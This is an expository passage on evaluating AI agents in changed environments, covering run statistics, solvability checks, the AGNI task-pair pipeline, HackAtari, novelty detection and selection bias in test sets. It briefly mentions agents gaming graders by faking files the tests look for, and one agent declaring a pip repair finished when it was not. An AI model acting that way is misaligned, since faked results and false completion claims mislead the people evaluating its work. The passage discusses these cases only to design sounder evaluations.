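For language models, results on individual tasks provide a better estimate than run totals do. If an agent solves a task in a share *q* of its *K* runs, the variance between attempts at that task is approximately

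*K* / (*K* − 1) × *q*(1 − *q*).

The evaluator averages this over all *N* tasks and divides by *N* × *K* to get the squared standard error from prediction noise. Wang simulated five runs of 100 questions with a 50% chance of success on each. The estimate based on the five totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate based on individual questions. The question-level estimate requires attempts at different questions to be independent. It does not capture training randomness, because retraining a model can change its answers to many questions at once.

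Standard confidence intervals are also unreliable when a test has few tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of different sizes and found that with 100 questions, standard 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time. These intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies treating averages of large samples as normally distributed. They fail most visibly when the answers are all right or all wrong, because the formula then gives a standard error of zero.

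Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula for proportions that remains sensible at 0% and 100%, or a simple Bayesian interval. The choice matters when an agent fails a changed task every time. After five failures in five independent runs, the standard interval for the success rate is 0% to 0%, while the 95% Wilson interval is 0% to 43%.

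## Checking that the task can still be done and that the change caused the drop

Repeated runs can show that a drop is real, but not that the changed task is fair. Bercasio and colleagues' agent won almost no Monopoly games when players owed rent only to owners in jail, and no VizDoom games when every rotation turned it a further 15 degrees left. Win rates this low could result from a hard test, an impossible one, or a bug in the code that applies the rule or counts the wins.

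In VizDoom, the agent normally turns in steps of 45 degrees, so under the new rule a left turn covers 60 degrees and a right turn covers 30. Right turns alone can point it in 12 directions, including straight ahead, straight back and directly to either side. The game therefore looks winnable, although only a player winning it under the new rule would confirm this.

In Monopoly, all three opponents follow the same strategy, so an easy check is to replace the learned agent with a fourth copy of that opponent. Turn order aside, each copy should win about a quarter of the finished games. If the fourth copy does so, the game is still winnable and the learned agent plays badly under the new rule. If all four copies almost never win, either the games are not finishing or the program is not recording the winners, and an evaluator could find out which by reading a few game logs.

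### The formal conditions

Dannenhauer and colleagues also give formal definitions of relevance, noticeability and controllability, their conditions for a change worth learning about. Some of the printed formulas contain small errors, so the versions below follow the paper's prose where it disagrees with the formulas.

Let σ be the original environment and σ′ the changed one. A *policy* π is a rule that picks the agent's next action based on everything the agent has done and observed. *E*(π, *s*, σ) is the average score π earns when it starts from state *s* in σ.

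- A change is **relevant** if, for some policy π and some starting state *s*, *E*(π, *s*, σ) ≠ *E*(π, *s*, σ′).
- It is **noticeable** if, from any starting state, there is a policy π and a set *T* of equally long histories of actions and observations such that *P*(*T* | π, σ′) > 1 − ε and *P*(*T* | π, σ) < ε, where ε is a small number.
- It is **controllable** if there is a policy π′ such that *E*(π′, *s*, σ′) > *E*(π\*, *s*, σ′) from every starting state *s*, where π\* is the best policy for the original environment.

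The printed formula for controllability uses ≤, but the text requires a strict improvement. With ≤, every change would count as controllable, because the old policy satisfies the formula when compared with itself.

Solvability is a separate condition, which requires some policy to complete the task in σ′ with a probability above zero, or above a minimum the evaluator sets.

The definition of controllability also assumes that the original environment has a single best policy. In the terminal task with the fake nohup command, starting the server with or without nohup works in the original environment. After the change, the policy without nohup does better than the one with it, and no other policy does better still. Whether the change is controllable therefore depends on which policy counts as π\*. An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by naming the strategy that the change is meant to defeat.

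Solvability is easiest to check with a complete model of the environment, because a planning program can then search for a way to reach the goal. Dannenhauer and colleagues suggest a filter to find changes that make a goal unreachable, and an evaluator could use the same filter to discard them. Automation matters because they estimate that a single edit to the data-network domain can produce at least 1.57 million versions.

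In 2022 they tested their 136 changes only for relevance, which is weak evidence that a change makes a demanding test. A few made the sample problems trivial, many made them easier, and only a few made them slightly harder.

### How AGNI checks a changed task

Terminal tasks have no complete model to search, so AGNI, the program Singh and colleagues use to build their task pairs, runs solutions instead. A language model writes the changed environment and an adapted reference solution, which should complete the task despite the change. If the environment fails to build or the solution fails, the language model gets one chance to fix its work. AGNI then keeps the pair only if it meets six requirements.

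1. **The instruction and the success criterion stay the same.** The edits are limited to what the change needs, and the instruction does not reveal the change.
2. **The adapted reference solution passes.**
3. **The original reference solution fails.**
4. **At least one of eight fresh runs passes.** The solver is GPT-5.5, which gets only the ordinary instruction.
5. **Successful runs show adaptation.** One review compares successful runs from before and after the change, looking for the expected difference in behaviour. Another goes through the eight new runs step by step. Every run that passed must contain evidence that the agent replaced the method that no longer worked.
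6. **No run games the grader**, for example by faking a file that the tests look for. A single attempt disqualifies the change, even if that run fails.

In the nohup task, the fake script sits in a folder that the system searches before the one containing the real command, so typing "nohup" runs the fake. The real command still works if the agent types its full path, and the server also starts without it. An adapted solution that uses either method passes, which shows that the task can still be done. A solution that still types "nohup" fails, which shows that the change defeats that strategy. Both solutions run in the same environment with the same grader, so a fault in either could not easily produce both results.

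The adapted solution can't show that an agent could discover the obstacle and find a way round it, because its author knows about the change. The eight fresh runs can show this. The review of successful runs then checks that the agent passed by adapting to the change. If GPT-5.5 had happened to launch the server without nohup from the start, it would have passed without adapting, and AGNI would have rejected the pair.

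These checks do not guarantee that the two environments differ only in the intended condition. One task asks the agent to recover lost edits to a website from the history kept by Git, a program that tracks versions of files. In the changed environment, Git reuses an earlier decision to keep the old text. But it also has a rebuilt project history, with simplified earlier versions and a named shortcut to the lost edits. The shortcut could make the task easier while the reused decision makes it harder, and the difference in scores combines both effects.

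To tell whether a drop comes from the reused decision or from a side effect of rebuilding the environment, an evaluator could test a third version that has the rebuilt history but not the reused decision. For the server task, the equivalent would be a fake nohup script that passes every request on to the real command. If scores fell in such a version, a side effect would be the cause.

A change can also interfere with the grader. In another task, the agent has to repair pip, Python's package installer, and the changed environment contains a setting that stops pip from finding packages. In one run, the agent left the setting in place and declared the job finished. The grader's set-up then failed, so the tests never ran. The agent deserved to fail here, but in a task unrelated to pip, a similar side effect could make correct work fail. Running the adapted reference solution would usually expose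 the problem, unless that solution also removed the setting.

GPT-5.5 proposes the changes, programs them, attempts the tasks and reviews the runs, so a consistent error could get through several checks. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this use of language models may introduce biases that the checks can't fully remove. The reference solutions are less exposed to this risk because they have to pass fixed tests.

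### What one success in eight establishes

The one-in-eight rule is as lenient for changed tasks as for original ones. The table repeats the earlier calculation, 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸, for other values of *p*, GPT-5.5's chance of solving the task in a single run.

| Solver's success rate on the changed task | Chance of at least one success in eight |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 30% | 94% |
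| 50% | 99.6% |

One success is good evidence that an agent can complete the task, but it doesn't show that the agent can do so reliably.

Eight failures are much weaker evidence that a task is impossible. A solver that completes a task 31% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing eight times in a row. A rule that discards tasks after eight failures throws out a solvable task with a 10% success rate 43% of the time.

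Singh and colleagues discard every task that GPT-5.5 can never solve, even when the adapted reference solution proves that the task is possible. The solver's ability therefore limits how hard the tasks can be, so they ran it at a higher reasoning setting than the other parts of AGNI. Run length also limits difficulty, because the solver had at most 32 turns and a task that needed 40 would have looked unsolvable. An evaluator who wants harder tasks can rely on the reference solution alone, but then has no evidence that any agent can find the workaround unaided.

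Unlike the lenient success rule, the rule against gaming the grader is strict, since one attempt to cheat in eight runs is enough for disqualification. If the solver attempts to cheat in 5% of its runs on a task, the chance of disqualification is 34%.

### Tracing failures to the change

An agent can also fail a solvable task for reasons unrelated to the change. Evaluators can identify some of these failures from logs. In the tests by Singh and colleagues, between 0% and 10% of failed runs on changed tasks never touched the altered component, depending on the model and the task set. The change is unlikely to have caused those failures. At most 2.7% of successful runs never touched the component.

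A run that used the altered component may still have failed for another reason. On one of the three task sets, Mistral-Large-3 failed 67.6% of its attempts at the original tasks and 89.7% at the changed ones, so roughly three-quarters of its failures on the changed tasks would have been expected even without the change.

The disclosure control gives more direct evidence. Singh and colleagues ran a third version of each task, in which the environment was changed and the instruction stated exactly how. It gave no advice on what to do about the change. They then calculated how much of the lost performance came back:

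recovery = (disclosed − changed) / (original − changed),

where each term is a success rate. If an agent solves 90% of the original tasks, 50% of the changed tasks and 80% of the changed tasks with disclosure, it recovers 30 of the 40 lost points, or 75%.

On the 140 task pairs, telling the agent about the change recovered an average of 71.7% of the gap, ranging from 59.2% to 82.1% across the seven models. The recovered part comes from having to discover and identify the change during the task, and the remaining 28% or so comes from having to work under the new condition even when the agent knows about it.

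Disclosure also helps to rule out a broken environment. If the server in the nohup task could not start at all, an agent that knew about nohup would still fail, so high recovery makes that kind of fault unlikely. Low recovery is ambiguous, because the environment could be broken or the workaround could be difficult.

A judge based on GPT-5.5 labelled how far each run got in dealing with the change. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised that something was wrong in about 80% of runs, so most of the gap can't be attributed to agents failing to notice the change. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% of runs and successfully revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20.

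Telling the agent what changed warns it that there is a problem and identifies the problem, and sometimes nearly gives away the solution. An agent that knows nohup is blocked has an obvious next step, and it can plan around the obstacle from the start instead of using turns on an approach that fails. To separate noticing from diagnosing, an evaluator could add a version in which the agent is told only that something in the environment is unusual.

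### Making the task easier

A more radical way to rule out difficulty as the cause of a drop is to make the changed task easier than the original. Blüml and colleagues did this with HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variations on Atari games, most of them meant to simplify the game. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari overwrites values in the game's memory during play. In one version of Pong, for example, it holds the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball moves towards the agent.

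Agents from six learning algorithms played 17 games and 32 variations, with 30 episodes for each combination. The agents had trained only on the original games and did not learn during the test. The table gives some results for three of the algorithms. The scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results and so limit the influence of unusually good or bad games.

| Game and variation | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
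|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Pong: opponent stops after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing: player's figure is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Bank Heist: two police cars give chase | 1,064 → 0 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 |

To check that the variations were no harder than the originals, Blüml and colleagues ran an online study with people who were not professional players. They report 128 participants in one place and 134 in another. Each person practised the original version of one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15.

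People's scores rose sharply in 11 of the 15 games and noticeably in two more. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation was a different maze. On the same 15 variations, IMPALA lost more than half of its advantage over random play in 10 games, and the other algorithms generally did worse.

The Bank Heist variation is a useful comparison for the VizDoom result. All five algorithms tested on it scored zero, yet people did only slightly worse than before the change. Zero scores from several independently trained agents are therefore not good evidence that a task is impossible, because the agents may all have learned strategies that fail in the same way.

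The human players all played the variation last, after about half an hour of practice, and they could keep learning during the final 15 minutes, while the agents could not. This weakens the comparison, because some of the rise in the human scores may come from practice. A second group that replayed the original game instead of the variation would show how much.

An easier game may also offer fewer points. In Kangaroo, the player earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching a joey at the top of the screen. Removing the monkeys makes the route safe but also removes a source of points. According to Blüml and colleagues, agents prioritized fighting enemies over the rescue. The collapse in their scores shows that they had not learned to rescue the joey reliably, but some of the points they lost were no longer available. Beginners who had earned little from punching monkeys could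 lose fewer points this way.

Freeway is a clearer case. The player guides a chicken across a road, and stopping the cars removes a danger but keeps the reward for crossing. IMPALA's slightly higher score confirms that crossing was still possible.

Some variations also help identify what an agent was relying on. Pong's opponent normally moves up and down with the ball, so an agent can judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. Holding the opponent's paddle still removes that cue without making the ball any harder to return, but the DQN and PPO agents went from winning easily to losing heavily.

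Blüml and colleagues compared PPO agents that saw the game Boxing differently. The agent that learned from ordinary images fell from 99 to −1 when its figure turned red. The other agent, which received simplified masks marking the objects on the screen, scored 96 with or without the colour change. The game's rules were the same for both, so the first agent's drop must come from how it processed the colours. Evaluators can test other tasks the same way by giving a second agent input that omits the changed feature and checking whether the drop disappears.

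### How hard the change is to detect

A change can be almost impossible to notice even when the task can still be done. Some of AGNI's changes produce no error message. In one task, the agent has to count the log file lines that contain certain words. The changed version stores the same text in a different encoding, so an ordinary search runs normally but reports zero matches. In one run, GPT-5.5 found the zeros suspicious but repeated its searches and submitted the zeros anyway.

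A low detection rate could reflect a poor agent or a change that left few clues. To separate the two, *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (Pinto, Xue and colleagues, 2023) calculates, without running any agents, how hard a change is to detect. The paper uses Angry Birds, where the player launches birds at structures that protect pigs. The changes alter objects' physical properties, such as the bounciness of wood, but not their appearance. An agent can detect such a change only by making an affected object move in a way that reveals it. For example, altered friction shows when a block slides but not when it falls.

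The calculation uses approximate rules of physics to predict which objects will move after each possible shot. It assumes an ideal observer that knows the normal physics perfectly and recognises any departure from it, so the result is a lower limit on the difficulty for real agents. The result combines two measures, each ranging from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest).

**Probabilistic interaction difficulty** depends on how many of the available targets would reveal the change. If a bird can reach *N* objects and hitting *n* of them would expose the change, the uninformative share is

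*M* = (*N* − *n*) / *N*.

If no target is informative, *M* is 1. The calculation then assumes that the player shoots at the target expected to move the most relevant objects. It updates the level, works out *M* again and repeats this until it reaches a shot that has an informative target. It then adds up the values of *M* and divides the total by the number of birds.

**Best-shot interaction difficulty** assumes the player always chooses the target expected to move the most relevant objects. If the change first shows on shot *k* of *B*, the difficulty is (*k* − 1) / *B*. If it never shows, the difficulty is 1.

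Suppose a level has four birds and ten reachable objects, three of which would reveal the change. The first measure is 0.7 / 4, or 0.175. If the best target is one of the three, the second measure is 0, and the average of the two is about 0.09. In another level with four birds, no first shot reveals the change, but half of the targets for the second shot do, including the best one. The first measure is then (1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.375 and the second is 1 / 4 = 0.25, for an average of about 0.31. The altered property could be the same in both levels, so the difficulty depends on both the change and the level.

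Pinto and colleagues compared these values with the performance of 20 people. Each participant played ten ordinary levels and then 15 altered ones, with one attempt at each. In the altered levels, pigs fell more slowly, wood was bouncier or stone was harder to destroy. People detected each change most often in levels rated easy and least often in levels rated hard. Everyone noticed the slower-falling pigs in the easy levels, and nobody noticed them in the hard ones.

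The number of shots people needed matched the ratings less consistently. For the tougher stone, people who detected the change took fewer shots in medium levels than in easy ones. Pinto and colleagues observed that some players had already noticed the change but fired again to make sure.

Comparisons between different changes should use the difficulty values rather than the labels. Pinto and colleagues sorted the levels for each change separately, labelling the lowest third of the difficulty values easy and the highest third hard, so a hard level for bouncy wood could have a lower value than a medium level for slow pigs.

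Detecting a change is also different from coping with it. A player might clear a level without noticing that the wood is bouncier, or notice that the stone is tougher and still run out of birds. To explain a drop, an evaluator therefore needs to record detection and task success separately.

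## Keeping, revising and discarding changes without biasing the test set

A test set can be misleading even if the evaluator has checked every change for solvability and for the cause of the performance drop. If the evaluator keeps the changes on which a baseline agent did badly, some will have been selected because the agent had unlucky runs, and the set will over-represent that agent's particular weaknesses. Fresh runs correct for the luck but not for the weaknesses, which are real and will show up again.

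### Selection on noise

Suppose that a baseline agent solves a task 80% of the time and that a change lowers this to 75%. The evaluator runs the agent 20 times in each environment and keeps the change if the observed drop exceeds 15 points. The observed drop has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 20) = 0.132,

or 13.2 points. The threshold lies 10 points above the true drop, which is 0.76 standard errors. If the observed drops follow a normal curve, about 22% of such changes pass. The average observed drop among those that pass is

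5 + 13.2 × 0.30 / 0.22 ≈ 23 points,

where 0.30 is the height of the standard normal curve at 0.76. When the evaluator runs the kept changes again, their average drop returns to about 5 points.

The normal curve is only an approximation. With 20 runs in each environment, the observed drop moves in steps of 5 points, so a drop of more than 15 points must be at least 20. An exact calculation shows that 17% of the changes would pass and that their average observed drop would be about 25 points. If the rule also accepted drops of exactly 15 points, about 28% would pass.

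Increasing the number of runs to 100 in each environment helps, because only about 4% of these weak changes then pass. The ones that pass still have an average observed drop of 17 points, because a change must show a drop of more than 15 points to pass.

Real candidates will differ in strength. Suppose 50 changes have a true drop of 5 points and another 50 a true drop of 25. By the same approximation, about 11 of the weak changes and 38 of the strong ones pass. The average observed drop in the kept set is 29 points, but the average true drop is 20. If the evaluator tests a second, equally good agent on the set and compares its results with the baseline agent's selection runs, the second agent will appear to cope about 9 points better.

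The same effect occurs on leaderboards, where people select models instead of changes. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) ranked models on half the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and customer-service tasks for agents, then scored them again on the other half. The top model's score was off by an average of 2.38 points. On the full SWE-bench Verified, they estimate that luck adds 0.9 points to the leading score of 79.2%. That benchmark has 500 tasks, so the scores of changes chosen on only 20 runs each could be much further off.

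Bercasio and colleagues used the same three tournaments to grade each Monopoly rule and to report its effect. This reuse could bias their results in principle, but with 30,000 games per rule the bias would be tiny compared with the shifts they found. Selection against their one learned agent is a more serious concern.

### Selection against one agent

Suppose agents A and B each cope with 70 of 100 changes. Both fail on the same 15, A alone fails on another 15, and B alone fails on a different 15. If an evaluator keeps only the 30 changes that A fails, A will cope with none of them and B with half, because the 15 changes that only B fails have been discarded. Fresh runs will give the same result because the failures are genuine.

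Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, make this argument about language tests built from examples that a chosen model, called the adversary, gets wrong. A new model can rank first on such a test by making fewer errors than the adversary or just by making different ones. They add that the method can remove whole skills from a test if the adversary has already mastered them. Theirs is a position paper, so they argue that the problem exists but don't measure its size.

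Later that year, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reported measurements on four language datasets filtered with 18 different adversaries. The filter trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations of the examples, removes the examples that the classifiers usually get right, and repeats the process on the rest.

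Stronger adversaries generally produced sets that were harder for every model. On one dataset, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%.

Filtering lowered the adversary's score more than the other models' scores. A model tested on a set filtered with its own base model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. Phang and colleagues trained the tested copy separately from the filtering copy, so the weaknesses the two shared came from the base model, and a new training run did not remove them.

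The rankings also changed with the choice of adversary when models that shared the adversary's base were excluded. This may be partly because all the models scored within a narrow band near chance on the hardest sets, where a few answers can reorder them. An evaluator could therefore get a different winner by choosing a different adversary, even if the adversary is not itself ranked.

In two of the datasets, five people had labelled each example, and filtering with stronger adversaries also left examples on which those people agreed less. Some of these examples may have been hard and others ambiguous or mislabelled.

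Keeping changes because the agent fails on them can raise the proportion that are defective. Suppose 5% of candidate changes make the task impossible, and all of these meet the threshold for a performance drop, while only 20% of the sound changes do. The impossible ones then make up 5 / (5 + 19), or 21%, of the kept set, compared with 5% of the candidates.

There is little evidence from newer systems. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, used models from five families to filter its questions. It compares the safety scores of those families with those of three models from outside them, and attributes the differences to capability instead of filtering. But a comparison between families can't easily separate the two, because the families differ in capability to begin with. Phang and colleagues' design isolates the effect of filtering better, because it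 compares the same model's rank with and without the filter. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent experiment on an agent benchmark.

### Revising a change until it passes

The six-step process that Bercasio and colleagues followed lets a developer revise and retest a change that hardly moves the baseline agent's score. Each retest is another chance to pass by luck. For the change with a true drop of 5 points, if no revision increases that drop and every attempt uses fresh runs in both environments, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.776ᵏ after *k* attempts.

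| Attempts | Chance of passing at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 5 | 72% |
| 10 | 92% |

A developer who keeps trying will succeed after four or five attempts on average, and will probably believe that the last revision caused the success.

Even without noise, each revision fits the change more closely to one agent. For *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, a set of 23 reasoning tasks, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) made each task harder or replaced it until two reference models, both versions of Google's Gemini, scored below 70%. Most tasks have 200 questions, so luck moves a score near 70% by only about 3 points, and the larger risk is that the tasks were fitted too closely to these two related models.

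One of their tasks asked for the truth value of logical expressions, and making the expressions longer didn't lower the reference model's score. Kazemi and colleagues found from its answers that it was evaluating the expressions with Python. They then replaced some of the logical values with statements in words and mathematics, which a single line of code can't evaluate. The revision was sensible because any model could have used the shortcut, but it also shows how a developer can learn one model's method and design against it. If another model had been solving the task by a different shortcut, testing against the reference model would have given no reason to remove it.

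People who write test questions while seeing a model's answers are in a similar loop. Phang and colleagues examined a dataset whose writers did this, trying to fool the model RoBERTa-Large in two of the three rounds. On the questions from those rounds, most models scored about as well as guessing, while RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below guessing. The researchers draw no strong conclusion from this because only two of the models they tested had served as adversaries in datasets like this one.

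The single repair that AGNI allows does not carry this risk, because it responds to a fault in the environment rather than to an agent's score. For each task, AGNI also gives the language model that proposes new candidates a history of the rejected ones, with the reasons. One reason for rejection is that GPT-5.5 never solved the changed task, so this history can steer later proposals towards changes that GPT-5.5 can handle.

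### The case for keeping only changes that matter

An evaluator may have good reason to select changes by their effect, since runs on changes that affect no agent cost money and dilute the results. If the purpose is to find faults in one agent before releasing it, the evaluator should be choosing changes that hurt that agent, and needs to correct only for effects that were due to chance. Selection becomes a problem when the evaluator uses the same set to compare that agent with others, or to estimate how often changes in general cause failures.

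AGNI also avoids the crudest form of selection, because it requires the original reference solution to fail rather than GPT-5.5's score to drop. Whether a known solution fails depends much less on luck than an agent's success rate does. Singh and colleagues then tested the models with five runs per task, separate from the eight used in construction.

To check that the changes were relevant to other models, they had GPT-5.5 list the tools, file paths and command patterns each change affected, then matched the list against the commands each agent ran. This produced the contact rates mentioned earlier, with 90.7% to 99.0% of runs touching the changed component and at most 2.7% of successful runs bypassing it.

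This rules out the possibility that other models solve these tasks without going near the change, but it doesn't show that the change affects them as much as it affects GPT-5.5. A command counts as contact even if the change has no visible effect on it. The contact rates were also about the same in the original environments, so the check mainly establishes that the models use the same tools. On one task set, for example, Mistral-Large-3 touched the relevant components in 91.7% of runs before the changes and 91.4% after them.

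Contact with the changes AGNI made also can't show whether other changes are missing. If Kimi-2.6 relies on an assumption that never appears in GPT-5.5's runs, AGNI has no basis for breaking that assumption.

The success rates are stronger evidence that the changes matter to other models, since all seven models did worse on the changed tasks in all three sets. On the 140 pairs, GPT-5.5 lost 22.5 points, while four of the other models lost more and two lost less.

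That result doesn't show that the set is neutral. AGNI builds changes around GPT-5.5's assumptions, which should make the set harder for GPT-5.5. But it discards every change that GPT-5.5 fails eight times, which should make the set easier for GPT-5.5 and would remove any change that only Kimi-2.6 could solve. AGNI also discards changes that tempted GPT-5.5 to cheat, but keeps those that would tempt only other models. GPT-5.5 is a strong agent anyway, so we can't tell from its scores how much these rules helped or hurt it.

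GPT-5.4-mini's result is also hard to interpret, because Singh and her co-authors evaluated it on sets they had sampled partly according to its own scores. The sampling could have raised or lowered the model's measured gap, depending on how many pairs with large drops it added or removed.

A direct test would be to build a second set from Kimi-2.6's runs, with Kimi-2.6 also doing the solvability checks, and run every model on both sets. If GPT-5.5 ranked higher on one set and Kimi-2.6 on the other, that would suggest the choice of construction agent affects the comparison.

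### Remedies and their costs

The simplest way to correct for lucky results is to select changes using one batch of runs and report their effects using another. Testing the 100 candidates in the mixed example takes 4,000 runs, and repeating the 49 that pass takes another 1,960. The evaluator then has to report the new results for all 49, because dropping the disappointing ones would select on noise again and require a third batch.

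Statistical correction takes fewer resources. Xu and colleagues draw many smaller samples of a benchmark's tasks and pick the top model in each. They measure how far that model's score in the sample exceeds its score on the full benchmark, then scale the average excess to the benchmark's full size. Subtracting the scaled excess reduced the average error in their split-half experiment from 2.38 points to 0.73. An evaluator could try something similar with recorded runs of each change, but Xu and colleagues tested the method only for ranking models.

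Using several baseline agents makes the test set less dependent on any one agent's weaknesses, but the rule for combining their results matters a great deal. The table assumes three agents that all start at an 80% win rate and have the same true drop, with chance affecting each agent's results independently. Each agent has 20 runs per environment and the same threshold of 15 points.

| Rule for keeping a change | Passes if the true drop is 5 points | Passes if the true drop is 25 points |
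|---|---|---|
| One agent's drop exceeds 15 points | 22% | 76% |
| Any of three does | 53% | 99% |
| All three do | 1% | 44% |
| The average of three does | 9% | 89% |

Averaging across three agents works well here, but takes three times the resources of using one. Requiring all three agents' performance to drop also discards changes that affect agents differently, which may be the most useful changes for comparing agents. Three versions of one model would add little, since they are likely to share weaknesses. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a diverse group of adversaries for similar reasons, but note that this takes far more resources and would still favour examples with contested labels.

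Agents can be compared more fairly if none of them helped build the test set. For example, an evaluator can build the set with one company's model and rank only other companies' models. This leaves the construction agent, often the strongest available, out of the ranking. Some bias can also remain if one of the ranked agents resembles the construction agent more than the others do. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the construction agent's own score to measure a set's difficulty.

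A fixed limit on revisions gives weak changes fewer chances to pass by luck, but the earlier table shows that about half of them still pass within three attempts. The evaluator therefore also needs to test the final version with fresh runs. The limit also means abandoning some ideas that one more revision might have rescued. Repairs to a broken environment needn't count towards the limit, as long as the evaluator decides on them without looking at the baseline agent's score.

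Finally, evaluators can publish the changes they discarded, with the results and the reason for each decision. Readers can then work out the average drop across all candidates and see how much the selection raised it. Singh and colleagues similarly report realism before and after selection. The 283 candidate pairs behind their 140-pair set had an average plausibility rating of 3.75 out of 5, against 3.73 for the pairs they kept, so the sampling barely changed average plausibility. Evaluators could report the same comparison for performance drops.

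Publishing discarded changes takes some work, and developers may train later agents on them, which would spoil them as future tests. Evaluators can instead keep the changes private and run the agents they are comparing on a random sample of the solvable ones. In the example with agents A and B, the 70 discarded changes include the 15 that only B fails. A random sample of 20 would contain about four of those 15, enough to suggest that B leads on the kept set because of how the evaluator chose it.

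## Comparing agents on a changed environment

Even when the changed tasks are solvable and fairly chosen, two evaluators can disagree about which agent coped better, because the same results can produce different rankings. Comparing two agents involves four success rates, two per agent (before and after the change), and the ranking can depend on how the evaluator combines them.

Singh and colleagues ran seven models on three sets of task pairs: 140 from Endless Terminals (ET-eval), 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2 (TB-2). The table gives each model's success rate on the original tasks, then on the changed ones.

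| Model | ET-eval | TB-Lite | TB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
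| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |

### Equal drops that are not equal

On TB-Lite, GPT-5.5 and Mistral-Large-3 lost almost the same number of percentage points. Other ways of summarising the same four numbers give different answers.

| Summary | GPT-5.5 | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | 21.5 | 22.1 |
| Share of successes lost | 23% | 68% |
| Failures after, as a multiple of failures before | 4.2 | 1.3 |
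| Loss in standard units | 0.92 | 0.81 |

The last row uses the normal-curve model from the discussion of baseline win rates. Mistral-Large-3 lost about three times as large a share of its successes as GPT-5.5 did, but GPT-5.5's failures grew by a much larger factor, and its drop was slightly larger in standard units. The choice of measure also changes how the seven models rank. On TB-Lite, Mistral-Large-3 has the third-smallest drop in points but the largest as a share of its original score.

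The right summary depends on the question. If a company gave each model 1,000 tasks like these, the change would lead to about 215 fewer successes with GPT-5.5 and 221 fewer with Mistral-Large-3, so percentage points are the natural unit for counting lost work. But these similar drops don't establish that the two models adapt equally well, because nobody observes that ability directly and success rates may not change in proportion to it.

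Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, made this argument about memory research. He imagined an experiment that tests people's recall after 5 seconds and after 20 seconds, in two conditions. A larger fall in recall in one condition does not by itself show that people forget faster there, because researchers rarely know the curve that links the quality of a stored memory to the chance of recalling it. Loftus drew four possible curves. The difference in forgetting remained with two of them, vanished with one and reversed with the other.

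*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) borrows an example from Loftus. On a 100 km trip, driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed is 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it is 60 km/h. Statisticians call such a difference between two differences an *interaction*. An interaction is *removable* if the scores can be rescaled, without changing their order, so that it disappears.

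Task success rates are especially prone to this problem. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* lists binary outcomes and bounded scales among the cases where interactions appear or disappear with the choice of scale, and a pass/fail success rate involves both. The problem is also easy to overlook. Wagenmakers and colleagues showed graphs of invented results to 100 people, mostly psychology students and academics, and only four identified the removable interaction as one that a change of scale could eliminate.

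### Reversals that hold on every scale

On ET-eval, GPT-5.4-mini started above Kimi-2.6 (94.5% against 92.7%) and ended below it (61.9% against 74.7%). No rescaling can undo this result. Let *f* be any rescaling that preserves order. Then *f*(94.5) is greater than *f*(92.7), and *f*(61.9) is less than *f*(74.7), so

*f*(94.5) − *f*(61.9) > *f*(92.7) − *f*(74.7).

GPT-5.4-mini therefore lost more on every such scale. In relative terms, for example, it lost 34% of its successes and Kimi-2.6 lost 19%.

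Evaluators can check for this pattern by writing each agent's two scores as a range. If both agents got worse and one range contains the other, the agent with the wider range lost more on every scale. For example, GPT-5.4-mini's range of 61.9 to 94.5 contains Kimi-2.6's, 74.7 to 92.7. The comparison also holds on every scale if one agent improves and the other gets worse, as when one of Blüml and colleagues' Asterix variations raised IMPALA's score and lowered DQN's.

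Singh and colleagues report that the reversals on ET-eval persist when they divide each drop by the original score. Their persistence adds no evidence, because this division cannot undo a reversal.

Seven models make 21 pairs on each task set, or 63 comparisons in all. Only six of them pass the range test:

- On ET-eval, GPT-5.4-mini lost more than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.5 lost more than Kimi-2.6, and GPT-OSS-120B lost more than Grok-4.20.
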